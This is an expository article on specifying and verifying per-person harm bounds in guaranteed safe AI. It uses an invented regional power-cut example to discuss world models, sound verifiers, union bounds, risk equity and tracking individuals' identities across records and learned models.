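# Representing individuals in world models so that limits on harm to each person can be checked

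## What a per-person harm bound is and what it takes to check one

A per-person harm bound limits the risk that an AI system may impose on any single individual. It requires that, for every person i, the probability that i's harm exceeds a threshold h be at most r. Most safety limits instead apply to a population, capping, for example, the average harm, the total harm, or the yearly frequency of accidents of a given size. A system can keep the average low while concentrating almost all of the risk on a few people, and a per-person bound is meant to prevent this. Checking such a bound generally requires a description of the world that represents each person separately.

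Such bounds fit naturally within guaranteed safe AI, a family of approaches that Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues defined in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). These approaches aim to provide a quantitative guarantee about an AI system's effects and let outsiders audit that guarantee before the system does any damage.

### The three parts of a guarantee

A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world. A safety specification formally defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then checks whether the system meets the specification in the world model and produces either a proof or a bound on the probability of failure.

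Dalrymple and colleagues propose this approach because they think testing alone leaves too much uncertainty. Testers can find failures for developers to fix, but finding no failures does little to show that none remain. Testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users got around its safeguards within a day. A million safe miles by a self-driving car are evidence of a low failure rate only as long as other drivers behave as they did during the test.

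Without a world model, a verifier can only check how a program's outputs relate to its inputs. That kind of checking has advanced considerably. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes proofs, written by the company's AI model Claude, of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. But harm to people usually depends on what happens after the output. The command "switch off Mill Street" is a nuisance or a danger depending on how long the shortage lasts and how often Mill Street has already lost power that month, neither of which can be determined from the code.

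In the formal version of the framework, a policy π is the AI system's rule for choosing each action based on everything it has observed and done so far. The world model m takes the current state of the world and an action, and returns probabilities for what comes next. The specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to a policy and a world model together, and the verifier computes or estimates that number. The system passes if the number falls in a permitted range.

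A per-person bound fits this mould as it stands. Write Hᵢ for the harm to person i, and let

ψ(π, m) = the largest value of P(Hᵢ > h) over all persons i,

with a permitted range from 0 to r. The difficulty moves into the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues require a model to describe the world finely enough to express the specification, and this specification mentions every person. They do not ask for a complete model of the world. A coarser one can even make verification easier, they note, though its predictions may lose accuracy. What a modeller has to work out, then, is which details a given bound can do without.

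### Power cuts in an invented region

In this invented example, a region has 1,000,000 residents, and an AI system decides which streets lose power when electricity runs short. The system must keep each resident's chance of more than 8 hours without power in a 720-hour month at or below 1 in 1,000. In the notation above, N is 1,000,000, h is 8 hours and r is 0.001. This limit still allows some harm. If every resident's modelled chance were exactly 1 in 1,000, an average of 1,000 people a month would go over 8 hours.

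By contrast, a limit requiring the average time without power to stay under 8 hours can be checked with a single running total. Each hour, the model adds the number of residents without power, and at the end of the month the total must be below 8,000,000 person-hours. Electricity companies already report a figure of this kind, the System Average Interruption Duration Index (SAIDI), which can be calculated without knowing who the affected customers were. Hawaiian Electric's *System Average Interruption Duration Index (SAIDI)* defines it as the length of each interruption multiplied by the number of customers affected, added up over all interruptions and divided by the number of customers served.

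An average can hide severe harm to a minority of residents. If 10,000 residents have no power for the entire month and everyone else has no cuts, the total is 7,200,000 person-hours and the average is 7.2 hours, so the region passes. *Customer-Focused Reliability Metrics* (2026), a review of American reporting rules by the consultancy Concentric Energy Advisors, describes a milder form of this in practice, where improving averages can obscure local areas in which supply stays poor.

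The industry has a partial remedy in an index called Customers Experiencing Long Interruption Duration (CELID), which gives the share of customers whose time without power reaches a threshold. Concentric Energy Advisors explain that CELID-8 tracks customers with eight or more cumulative hours without power in a year. Electricity Canada's *CTAIDI and CELIDt Reporting* warns that the threshold sometimes applies to the cumulative total and sometimes to a single outage. Two five-hour cuts would break an 8-hour limit on the cumulative total but not one on single outages. The invented region uses the cumulative total over a month.

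CELID is much closer to a per-person bound than SAIDI is, because a company has to keep each customer's own total to calculate it. But it is still a share of a population. If exactly 1,000 residents go over the limit every month, with 9 hours of outages each, the share is 0.1 percent whether the system picks a new thousand at random each month or always cuts off the same thousand at the end of one weak line.

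| What happens each month | Average hours without power | Share of residents over 8 hours | Highest risk to any one resident | Per-person bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same 10,000 residents have no power all month | 7.2 | 1% | 1 | violated |
| The same 1,000 residents lose 9 hours | 0.009 | 0.1% | 1 | violated |
| A random 1,000 residents lose 9 hours | 0.009 | 0.1% | 0.001 | met |

The last two rows have the same average and the same share, but only the last is acceptable. To tell them apart, a model needs a variable Hᵢ for each resident that counts the hours their street has been dark. That takes a million variables, whereas the average required only one running total.

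### What the model records

The state of a model is everything it records about the world at one moment. A population model records how many people are in each condition, such as with or without power, but not which people. A person-level model keeps a separate state for each person. Adding detail to a population model does not turn it into a person-level one. For example, a modeller could count how many residents have lost no hours of power so far, how many have lost one, and so on past eight. These counts would give the exact share of residents over the limit in any month, but the last two rows of the table would still be indistinguishable.

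A person-level model can always be added up to get the counts, but drawing conclusions about each person from the counts requires a further argument. This could be a reason to think that the system treats all residents alike, or a proof that the coarse model is a sound abstraction, which roughly means that any violation in the finer model also appears in the coarse one. Modellers have a strong motive to look for such arguments because models that track only counts have far fewer states. If a model of one million residents records only whether each one has power, the count can take 1,000,001 values, while the person-level state can take 2^1,000,000.

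### What "1 in 1,000" means in a model

The probability in the bound comes from the model. The model includes random events such as storms, equipment failures and swings in demand, and the AI system may also make some choices at random. Once the system's policy is fixed, the model gives a probability to every way the month could unfold. The risk to resident i is the total probability of the outcomes in which i loses more than 8 hours.

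Modellers sometimes cannot justify assigning probabilities to an outcome, such as how many households will turn down their heating when the operator asks. Dalrymple and colleagues call this Knightian uncertainty, as distinct from Bayesian uncertainty, which a modeller can express as probabilities. To cover Knightian uncertainty, they let a world model return a set of probability distributions. For human behaviour, they suggest that the model list a range of possible behaviours and that the verifier check the specification against each one. The per-person bound must then hold for every resident under every distribution in the set.

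A verifier's guarantee is only as reliable as the model it checks. Dalrymple and colleagues show that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a specification proved over n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose the model of the invented region takes hourly steps and has at most a one-in-a-million chance of error at each. Over 720 hours, the chance of at least one error is at most about 0.0007. For one resident, model error could therefore account for 0.0007 of the permitted 0.001, before counting any shortages the model predicts. If the chance of error is one in 100,000 per step, the figure rises to about 0.007, seven times the whole allowance. So a small r requires a very accurate world model, however many people it represents.

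*Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that predictive accuracy alone cannot establish the safety of a learned world model, because errors in its observations, memory or dynamics can lead to unsafe decisions. This matters for a per-person bound because a model could forecast regional demand almost perfectly and still be badly wrong about one street. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that AI agents should learn models that people can analyse formally as well as use for prediction. Similarly, Dalrymple and colleagues, in ranking ways of building world models, place a trained black-box simulator just above having no model at all, and causal models that human experts have fully audited well above the simulator.

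### Soundness

A verifier is sound if it never reports a bound as met when the bound is violated in the model. On the 0-to-10 scale that Dalrymple and colleagues use for verifiers, this is level 9, where the true probability of failure is no higher than the value the verifier reports.

A sound verifier can overestimate a resident's risk but must never underestimate it. Suppose a resident's true risk in the model is 0.0007. A sound verifier might report "at most 0.0009" and certify the system for that resident. It might instead report "at most 0.0015" and withhold the certificate, which would frustrate the operator, but the verifier would still be sound. It must never report "at most 0.0009" for a resident whose risk is 0.002.

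Simulation without further safeguards can pass a system that puts a resident over the limit. Suppose a verifier simulates 1,000 months, sees that a certain resident never loses more than 8 hours, and passes the system. If that resident's real monthly risk in the model is 0.002, double the limit, the simulation will still show no such loss about 13 percent of the time. If many of a million residents are over the limit, some false passes are close to certain. A certificate based on samples therefore has to come with a number α, the maximum allowed chance that the certificate is wrong.

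### Where the work stands

A verifier cannot choose the 8-hour and 1-in-1,000 figures. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that specifications should encode a society's own risk criteria, ideally after collective deliberation. That deliberation has barely begun. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the British House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists defining harms and acceptable risks first among the gaps in the country's AI rules. Dalrymple has also proposed specifying safety as respect for each person's boundaries, with a score that depends on the person who fares worst.

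Much of the work on tools for writing and checking specifications is done under Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. The original plan was to build AI systems with mathematical guarantees and try them in safety-critical industries. An archived call on the funding page of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists energy networks as an example.

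In November 2025 the programme changed direction. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon supply many of the skills the programme had meant to develop. ARIA cancelled an £18 million machine-learning strand and put the money into a broader toolkit for modelling and proof. It later dropped a planned call for applications in physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. It now funds eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page.

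Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, set out a new plan in May 2026 that still aims to state bounds on harm. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* calls for specifications that include probabilistic claims about how events unfold over time, and counterfactual queries, which compare what happens with what would have happened otherwise. Ammann's example is an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome, relative to a world in which the system does nothing. The power-cut limit also bounds the probability of harm, but it consists of a million such bounds, one for each person. ARIA's theory teams are also designing a format for proof certificates, which ARIA's *Funded projects* describes as efficiently checkable arguments that a controller, combined with a world model, satisfies its specification.

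Energy dispatch remains on Ammann's list of possible applications. The open call, however, asks for security software, and the programme ends in late 2027.

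## Writing the bound so that it protects each person

"Residents face at most a 1 in 1,000 risk of a long power cut" could refer to the average resident, to every resident, or to the chance that anyone at all has a long cut. These readings agree if the permitted risk is zero, because if no resident has any risk, the average risk and the chance that anyone is harmed are also zero. One specification that Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, that an AI system never take an action that may plausibly cause a human to be harmed, is close to permitting no risk. A power grid cannot meet such a standard. Ovalle, Mazzadi and colleagues (2025) note in *Event Constrained Programming* that it may be impractical to design a grid that stays within its limits in every extreme weather event, such as a category 5 hurricane. Once a specification permits some risk, the three readings set different limits.

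### Four statements and how they relate

Write pᵢ for P(Hᵢ > h), the risk that person i's harm exceeds the threshold. The four limits are:

- Average limit: the expected value of (H₁ + … + H_N)/N is at most a.
- Marginal guarantee: (p₁ + … + p_N)/N ≤ r.
- Per-person bound: pᵢ ≤ r for every person i.
- Any-person bound: P(Hᵢ > h for at least one person i) ≤ q.

A marginal guarantee covers a person drawn at random, whose risk is the average of everyone's risks, so one resident's high risk can be hidden by the low risks of others. *An Analysis of First-Order Logics of Probability* distinguishes this from a statement about a particular individual. The probability that a randomly chosen bird flies depends on how many birds fly, while the probability that one particular bird, Tweety, flies is taken over the different ways the world might be. The per-person bound consists of a million statements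 like the one about Tweety, one for each resident. The marginal guarantee averages over residents as well as over ways the world might be.

When q equals r, the any-person bound implies the per-person bound, because whenever person i is harmed, someone is harmed. The per-person bound implies the marginal guarantee, because an average cannot exceed the largest number in it. Neither converse holds, and a limit on average harm neither implies nor follows from any of the other three. The three patterns of power cuts from the earlier table and a fourth pattern provide the counterexamples, with a = 8 hours and r = q = 0.001.

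| What happens each month | Average limit | Marginal guarantee | Per-person bound | Any-person bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same 10,000 residents have no power all month | met (7.2 hours) | violated (0.01) | violated (1) | violated (1) |
| The same 1,000 residents lose 9 hours | met (0.009 hours) | met (0.001) | violated (1) | violated (1) |
| A random 1,000 residents lose 9 hours | met (0.009 hours) | met (0.001) | met (0.001) | violated (1) |
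| Everyone loses exactly 8 hours, except that with probability 0.001 the whole region has no power all month | violated (8.712 hours) | met (0.001) | met (0.001) | met (0.001) |

The marginal guarantee can also fail to protect people in less extreme cases than the second row. It would allow 100,000 residents to each have a risk of 1 in 100, ten times the limit, as long as the other 900,000 had none.

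The last row fails the average limit because the other three statements restrict how often people go over 8 hours, but not by how much. These statements keep the average from exceeding 8.712 hours only because a month has 720 hours. They would not limit the average at all for a harm with no maximum, such as a financial loss.

A low enough average would protect everyone. By Markov's inequality, a resident's chance of losing power for 8 hours or more is at most their expected hours without power divided by 8. But a single resident could account for the region's total expected hours without power, so guaranteeing the per-person bound would require keeping that total at or below 0.008 person-hours a month, or about 29 seconds shared among a million people.

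### The union bound

The union bound, also called Boole's inequality, connects each person's risk to the chance that anyone comes to harm:

P(Hᵢ > h for at least one person i) ≤ p₁ + … + p_N.

The proof uses the number of people who come to harm. This number is at least 1 if anyone does and 0 otherwise, so its expected value, p₁ + … + p_N, is at least the probability that anyone comes to harm.

With r = 1/1,000 and N = 1,000,000, the sum can reach 1,000, which is the average number of people a month that the per-person bound still allows the system to harm. A probability can't exceed 1 anyway, so a ceiling of 1,000 doesn't limit it.

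Suppose the operator wants at least 95 percent of months to pass without anyone going over 8 hours, so q = 0.05. Dividing q equally among the residents gives r = 0.05/1,000,000 = 5×10⁻⁸, or 1 in 20 million, which is 20,000 times stricter than the original limit. The world model must also be far more accurate, since the 0.0007 monthly chance of model error in the earlier example is about 14,000 times the new limit.

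*Optimization for One, Feasibility for Most* (2026) describes the same equal division for optimisation problems with several uncertain constraints, and notes that this division ignores dependence between the constraints. If residents' power cuts were independent, the exact calculation would raise r only to about 5.13×10⁻⁸. But people on the same street lose power together. If the million residents lived on 20,000 streets of 50 people each, the 0.05 would need to be divided among only 20,000 events, and r could be 2.5×10⁻⁶.

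The shares need not be equal either. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) allows each constraint its own share, as long as the shares add up to no more than the joint limit. Unequal shares are reasonable for parts of a machine but can be unfair to people. If one resident had a monthly risk of 0.04 and everyone else had none, the any-person bound of 0.05 would hold, yet that resident's risk would be 40 times the 1-in-1,000 limit. An operator who wants to limit each person's risk as well as the risk that anyone is harmed therefore has to write both bounds.

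### "For every person" inside and outside the probability

The per-person and any-person bounds contain the same phrase in different places:

for every person i, P(Hᵢ ≤ h) ≥ 1 − r

P(for every person i, Hᵢ ≤ h) ≥ 1 − q.

When the phrase is outside, the bound is a million separate limits, which optimisation researchers call individual chance constraints. A verifier can check each one using only the probabilities of that resident's hours without power, and can identify any resident for whom the bound fails. When the phrase is inside, the bound is a single joint chance constraint. To check it exactly, the verifier must know how likely different residents' long power cuts are to fall in the same month.

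*Evaluating risky prospects* (Bovens, 2014) gives an example with three people and three equally likely states of the world. Contaminated food kills one person on average in each of the following patterns.

| Pattern | Each person's risk | Expected deaths | Chance that someone dies | Chance that all die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated: all die in one state, none in the others | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
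| Anti-correlated: a different person dies in each state | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Focused: the same person dies in every state | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A per-person bound of 1/3 rules out only the focused pattern. An any-person bound of 1/3 rules out every pattern except the correlated one, which is the only one in which all three people can die together. So an any-person bound can favour a policy that concentrates its harm in a few very bad months, and the per-person bound does not prevent this either. For example, a policy that blacks out the whole region with probability 0.001 each month, and otherwise cuts nobody off, satisfies both bounds at 0.001.

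Ralph Keeney, in *Equity and Public Risk*, argued that avoiding catastrophes conflicts with sharing risk equally. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, explain that this result assumes independent risks. Under that assumption, moving risk from a more exposed person to a less exposed one always makes the distribution of deaths more catastrophic. When risks are not independent, the conflict can disappear. In one of their examples, two people have independent risks of 1/2 and 1/4, so both die with probability 1/8. After a transfer, each has a risk of 3/8 and they never both die. A grid operator has some control over whether harms coincide, because it chooses which streets lose power together. Cutting off a random 1,000 residents each month shares the risk equally and never harms more than 1,000 at once.

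People seem to care whether harms happen together. *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk* compares the certain loss of one unidentified life with independent risks of 1/N for each of N people. In a large population, the independent risks give about a 26 percent chance of two or more deaths. Most respondents showed an aversion to catastrophe, which favours the certain loss. But if the unidentified victim is equally likely to be anyone, each person's risk is 1/N in both cases, so a per-person bound allows both or neither.

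An operator worried about large blackouts can bound the probability of a different condition. Ovalle and colleagues extend joint chance constraints beyond requiring every condition to hold, for example to meeting the demands of only a certain subset of customers. In the region, a separate limit could allow at most a 1 percent chance that more than 2,000 residents go without power for more than 8 hours in the same month.

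### Whether to add up the risks

*On Modeling Human Perceptions of Allocation Policies with Uncertain Outcomes* (Heidari, Barocas and colleagues, 2021) represents a policy as a list of risks (p₁, …, p_N), one for each person. The sum of the list is the expected number of people harmed, and a per-person bound limits the largest entry. In the paper's example, a policymaker must allocate one unit of harm among 100 people. Harming Bob for certain gives the list (1, 0, …, 0), a coin toss between Bob and Chloe gives (1/2, 1/2, 0, …, 0), and a lottery among everyone gives (0.01, …, 0.01). All three lists add up to 1.

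The equivalent choice in the region is between an option that makes one resident certain to go over 8 hours and an option that gives every resident a 1 in 1,000,000 risk of doing so. A rule that only adds up harm ranks them equally, while the per-person bound rejects the first and accepts the second.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, consider policies described this way and conclude that summing expected harm can give the wrong answer. They observe that people find it especially troubling to single out one victim. They also compare two policies that each harm 1,000 people out of 100,000, and argue that we would feel quite differently if the 1,000 all came from one identifiable group than if they were picked by chance. Summing can also go wrong when harms differ in severity. According to the philosopher Alastair Norcross, most people think one premature death is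 worse than any number of moderate headaches, but if each headache counts as a fixed amount of harm, enough headaches must outweigh the death.

Beckers and colleagues discuss two alternatives. One, taken from Heidari and colleagues, replaces each probability with a weighted version that reflects how people perceive it. This may explain people's reactions, but it would be a poor basis for a safety limit. People often overestimate small risks, so spreading harm thinly can make the total feel worse. Heidari and colleagues prove that, under one widely used weighting function, the total perceived harm from allocating one unit of harm is lowest when two people each face a 50 percent risk. Applied to an expected 1,000 harms a month in the region, their result would put almost all the risk on at most about 2,700 residents, each with more than a one-in-three chance of going over 8 hours. Heidari and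 colleagues stress that they are describing preferences, not recommending policies. Their examples include the American military draft, which concentrated the risk on certain age groups partly to spare others years of uncertainty.

The other alternative is to add up the harm but impose a penalty if any group on a list drawn up in advance suffers much more, on average, than the population does. A group can be a single person, so if the list included each resident separately, the rule would resemble a per-person bound, though it would compare each resident with the average instead of a fixed limit. If every policy incurred the penalty, the rule would also still rank them by total harm, whereas a per-person bound would reject them all.

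There is also a strong case for summing harm across people. Bernard and colleagues call the expected number of deaths perhaps the most common measure of social risk, and ignoring the total can lead to many more people being harmed. Suppose one policy gives each of a region's million residents a monthly risk of 0.001, while another gives 100 residents on a weak line a risk of 0.5 and everyone else none. The first policy harms 1,000 people a month on average and the second harms 50, but only the first meets the per-person bound. If the operator could spread the 50 harms evenly across the region, each resident's risk would be 1 in 20,000, which also meets the bound. But if the line itself is the problem, the operator may have to repair it or accept many more long cuts elsewhere.

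Stefánsson's *In defence of Pigou-Dalton for chances* considers two patients with equal claims to a single kidney. Tossing a coin gives each a 50 percent chance of survival, while choosing one patient outright gives them chances of 1 and 0. Exactly one patient lives either way. A principle called State Dominance holds that an option is at least as good as another if it does at least as well however the world turns out. If it makes no difference which patient survives, the principle implies that the coin toss is no better than choosing outright. Stefánsson thinks the coin toss is better and rejects State Dominance, arguing that it can prevent a planner from properly respecting people's preferences.

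The two approaches can work together, with the bound excluding some policies and the sum ranking the rest. An operator could minimise the expected number of long cuts among the policies that keep every resident's risk at or below 0.001. In the weak-line case, the bound would still cause extra long cuts, but the operator could calculate how many and decide whether repairing the line is worth the money.

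### A harm variable for each person

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that blocks an AI system's actions when the probability of harm is too high. It represents harm with one variable, H, which equals 1 if harm occurs and 0 otherwise. Since nobody knows the true theory of the world, the guardrail keeps a set of theories that are plausible given the data. It blocks an action if the probability that H = 1 is above a threshold under any theory in the set.

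A single H doesn't record who is harmed. If H = 1 means that at least one resident goes more than 8 hours without power, the guardrail enforces an any-person bound. If it means that more than 1,000 residents do, the guardrail limits large blackouts. Under either definition, the probability that H = 1 is the same whether the same 1,000 people are cut off every month or a random 1,000 are.

To protect each person, the specification needs a variable Bᵢ for every resident i, equal to 1 if Hᵢ > h and 0 otherwise. The guardrail then blocks an action if, under any plausible theory, the probability that Bᵢ = 1 exceeds the threshold for any resident.

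Adding residents does not weaken the guarantee. Bengio and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory always stays in the plausible set, as long as it had some weight at the start and the set is wide enough. While it is there, the highest probability that any theory in the set gives an event is at least the event's true probability. This holds for all residents at once, so there is no need to divide δ among a million people, though that can be necessary when a verifier estimates each person's risk from samples.

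Choosing the most pessimistic theory separately for each person makes the guardrail more cautious. The theory for one resident might assume a faulty transformer on Mill Street and the theory for another a faulty cable across town, so an action has to pass under both. Even with a single harm variable, the guardrail rejected almost every action in simulations by Bengio and colleagues when the set of theories was large. Their simulation ended if no action was left, but a power grid has to keep running.

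The guardrail also checks one action at a time, while the region's limit applies to a whole month. Bengio and colleagues point out that a 10 percent chance of death at each of 25 steps gives about a 93 percent chance of death overall. For the power cuts, Bᵢ could record whether resident i passes the 8-hour mark in the coming hour. An hourly threshold of 0.001/720, or about 1.4 in a million, would keep the risk over the month's 720 hours within 0.001 by the union bound, as long as the true theory stays in the set. Once a resident has lost exactly 8 hours, any further cut is certain to break the limit, so the guardrail would block it.

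## Who is in the model and what it records about each person

The harm variable Hᵢ adds up a resident's hours without power over a month, so the label i has to be a persistent identity, one that refers to the same person at hour 1 and hour 720. The model must also include enough information about each person to calculate their risk. If either is missing, even a sound verifier can certify a system that harms someone far beyond the limit.

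### Registers of people

The simplest model has a fixed register, a list of the region's 1,000,000 residents that stays the same all month. *Unifying Logic and Probability*, a review of languages for building probabilistic models, describes two assumptions behind such a list. Under the unique names assumption, different names always refer to different people. Under the domain closure assumption, nobody exists except the people named. In the review's example, a database lists Bill as the father of William and of Junior. Under both assumptions, Bill has exactly two children. Without them, William and Junior could be one child with two names, and Bill could have other children whom the database leaves out.

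A register can also let people enter and leave through births, deaths and moves, but then the specification needs extra rules. Suppose a resident who depends on a medical device dies in the third hour of a power cut. If the count stops at death, the total stays at 3 hours, under the 8-hour limit. The specification could instead treat any death during a cut as a violation. It also needs a rule for a baby born with 10 days of the month left, who has only 240 hours in which to exceed the limit. That rule could give the baby the full 1-in-1,000 allowance or a third of it.

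A person who might never arrive poses a subtler problem. Suppose someone has a 1 percent chance of moving into the region and would face a 5 percent risk there. The chance that this person both arrives and goes over 8 hours is 0.0005, which is within the limit. Yet anyone who does arrive faces 50 times the permitted risk. The bound should therefore be conditional on being in the region:

P(Hᵢ > h, given that i is present) ≤ r.

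In an open-universe model, even the number of people and their identities are uncertain. *BLOG* (Milch, Marthi and colleagues, 2005) introduced a language for writing such models. A BLOG model generates a possible world step by step, and some steps add objects. An example in *Unifying Logic and Probability* has 317,680,374 possible worlds, even with at most three earthquake regions and four houses in each. In the power-cut region, a similar model could assign probabilities to the number of lodgers in each house.

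Open-universe models can find things that nobody has listed. One of them, NET-VISA, infers earthquakes and explosions from the signals of a worldwide sensor network. In 2009 it missed 11.1 percent of events of magnitude 3 to 4, while the United Nations' automated bulletin missed 27.4 percent. The main obstacle to using open-universe models is computation. Arora, de Salvo Braz and colleagues (2012), in *Gibbs Sampling in Open-Universe Stochastic Languages*, made BLOG much faster by using more of the evidence to propose new values. According to *Unifying Logic and Probability*, general-purpose methods were still too slow for most real applications.

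Such a model also has trouble expressing a per-person bound. *Nonparametric Bayesian Logic* (2012) explains that the symbol for an unknown object can refer to different objects in different possible worlds, so "lodger 1 on Mill Street" might be Anna in one world and Ben in another. A verifier can compute the chance that some lodger goes over 8 hours, which is enough for an any-person bound. But the risk it computes for "lodger 1" blends Anna's risk with Ben's, much as a marginal guarantee does.

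### Labels for people and labels for roles

"The resident of flat 12" describes a role that different people can fill at different times. Electricity companies' records tend to use such labels, because a customer is usually an account at an address. Electricity Canada notes that a company must retain the identity of each interrupted customer to calculate one index, the average total time without power among customers who had any interruption. If that identity is an account number, the total is for the account rather than for a particular person.

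Suppose flat 12 loses power for 5 hours on day 5 and another 5 hours on day 20. Anna lives there until day 10, when she moves to flat 40 across town and Ben moves into flat 12 from outside the region. Flat 40 loses power for 5 hours on day 25.

| Label | Hours without power | Over 8 hours? |
|---|---|---|
| Flat 12 | 10 | yes |
| Flat 40 | 5 | no |
| Anna | 10 | yes |
| Ben | 5 | no |

Flat 12's total is over the limit, although nobody lost more than 5 hours there. Anna's own total is over the limit, but neither flat's total includes all the hours she lost.

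A model can still store power cuts by address, as long as it also stores where each person lives at each hour. Write aᵢ(t) for person i's address at hour t, and let D(a, t) be 1 if address a has no power in that hour and 0 otherwise. Then

Hᵢ = D(aᵢ(1), 1) + D(aᵢ(2), 2) + … + D(aᵢ(720), 720).

### One person with several records

Suppose a resident loses power three times in a month, for 4 hours each time. The total of 12 hours is over the limit. But if the register has three records for this resident and each cut goes into a different one, every record shows 4 hours and the check passes. If this happens in 1 month out of 100, the resident's true risk is 0.01, ten times the allowed risk, but the risk calculated from each record is zero. Splitting a record can only hide harm, because no part of a total is larger than the total.

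The error can also cause more harm. An AI system that spares residents who are close to 8 hours would treat this person as three people with 4 hours to spare each, and might cut the person off again.

Split records are common when the data contain no reliable identifier. *Unifying Logic and Probability* reports that in 2002 the citation database CiteSeer listed more than 120 distinct books by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, although they are known for a single joint textbook.

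Hagger-Johnson, Harron and colleagues (2015), in *Data linkage errors in hospital administrative data when applying a pseudonymisation algorithm*, measured the problem in health records. They tested the rules that England's hospital statistics used to recognise returning patients. Two records counted as the same patient if the sex and date of birth agreed and one further condition held:

- the National Health Service (NHS) numbers agreed;
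- the hospital's own patient number and the postcode agreed; or
- the postcodes agreed and the NHS numbers did not conflict.

The researchers applied these rules to 166,406 admissions to children's intensive care, where a separate, carefully checked number identified each patient. The rules missed 4.1 percent of the true matches, and the resulting readmission rate was 3.8 percent too low. Readmissions, like repeated power cuts, can be seen only when one person's records are linked.

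Better matching can recover much of the loss. In a simulation in *Utilising identifier error variation in linkage of large administrative data sources*, the true readmission rate was 8.8 percent and 30 percent of NHS numbers contained errors. Standard matching gave a rate of 7.4 percent, or 6.9 percent when the errors were in records that also had other errors. Matching that allowed error rates to vary between groups of patients gave 8.7 percent.

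A low average error rate does little to support a per-person bound, because some people's records are much worse than others'. Hagger-Johnson and colleagues found that the odds of a missed match were 3.6 times as high for Black patients as for White patients, and that younger children were also at greater risk. *GUILD*, a set of guidelines for linking data, includes homeless people among the groups for whom small error rates can seriously bias results. *Challenges in administrative data linkage for research* lists changes of surname and address among the causes of missed matches. So people who move are especially likely to have split records, and a model must add up their hours across two addresses.

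### Shared records and missing people

Merging two people's records can produce a false alarm. If two residents lose 5 hours each and share a record, the record shows 10. This errs on the side of caution as long as the record includes every hour either person loses, because the total is then at least as large as each person's own.

But a merged record may keep only one person's details. If it lists an address on Mill Street, the model will leave out power cuts at the other person's home on Station Road. In the hospital study, false matches were much rarer than missed ones, at 0.2 percent of the records that belonged to different patients. A missing NHS number contributed to about three quarters of them. For example, the third rule would match same-sex twins at one address if neither had an NHS number on file. Their merged record might then list a backup battery that only one of them has.

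People missing from the register have no Hᵢ, so the bound does not cover them. They might include lodgers, people sleeping in a shelter and newborn babies. A certificate covering all 1,000,000 registered residents would still be valid no matter how long these people went without power.

A modeller can cover some of the people the model doesn't name by adding people without specific identities. *Polynomial-Time Relational Probabilistic Inference in Open Universes* (2025) does something similar in logic, adding a small number of generic names to the known ones. The number depends on how deeply the rules nest phrases such as "for every person". Rules about one person at a time need one generic name, and rules that relate a resident to a carer need two.

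For the power cuts, the modeller could give every street a generic resident who stays at home all month. If the bound holds for a street's generic resident, it also holds for everyone else who stays on that street, registered or not. It may still fail for an unregistered person who loses 5 hours of power on one street, moves, and loses another 5. Covering people who move once would require a generic resident for every pair of streets and every possible moving time.

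### Identity in learned models

A world model learned from video does not start with a register of people. Many such models are object-centric, meaning they divide each frame among a fixed number of vectors called slots, ideally with one object in each. *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) points out that when a model learns from still images, the order of its slots may change between time steps. Its planner starts each step's slots from the previous step's to keep them in order. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (2026) uses slot models trained on video because, for world modelling, keeping each object in the same slot matters more than outlining it accurately in every frame.

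Objects that disappear from view are especially hard to follow. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *TSA*, describe a video in which a capsized kayak hides a kayaker. The model keeps updating the kayaker's slot, which fills with features of the kayak, and a different slot represents the kayaker when they reappear. *iSEE* (2026) traces such losses to storing an object's appearance and position in a single vector, and to fully updating every slot even when its object is invisible.

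Nguyen and colleagues give each slot a learned activation score α between 0 and 1:

new state = α × (state suggested by the current frame) + (1 − α) × (previous state).

When the object is hidden, α should fall towards 0, so the slot keeps its old contents. The researchers tested this on OVIS, a set of crowded videos with many hidden objects. They used IDF1, a score out of 100 for how consistently each object keeps one correct label. Earlier methods scored at most 4.3. The new one scored 36.9 overall, but only 22.0 for objects hidden for more than 20 frames.

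Systems built to track people do much better, but they still mistake one person for another. *CoWeave* (2026) tests tracking systems on 10,783 cases in which someone left one camera's view and entered another's. Four published systems gave the person somebody else's identity in 5.9 to 8.3 percent of cases. The paper's own system did so in 2.5 percent and was correct in 86.5 percent. The remaining 11 percent included people who received a new label, which splits their record. When the cameras observed someone at least 30 more times after they arrived, the paper's system kept the right identity throughout in 82.1 percent of cases.

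In one of the paper's examples, two similarly dressed people walk side by side and a tracker swaps their identities. A swap can hide harm, as a split can. Suppose Anna has lost 5 hours of power and Ben none when their labels are swapped. Anna then loses 5 more hours, which are added to Ben's record. Each record now shows 5 hours, although Anna has lost 10.

CoWeave stores each observation with a probability for each person it might belong to, and revises these probabilities as evidence arrives. When the researchers replayed 100 wrong assignments, 69 were correct by the thirtieth later observation, compared with none when assignments were fixed. Revision does not change identities the system has already reported, so an operator who relied on those reports would have acted on the wrong totals. The system can also leave an identity open, as it did in all 431 arrivals where nothing distinguished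 the candidates. A verifier would then at least know where to assume the worst.

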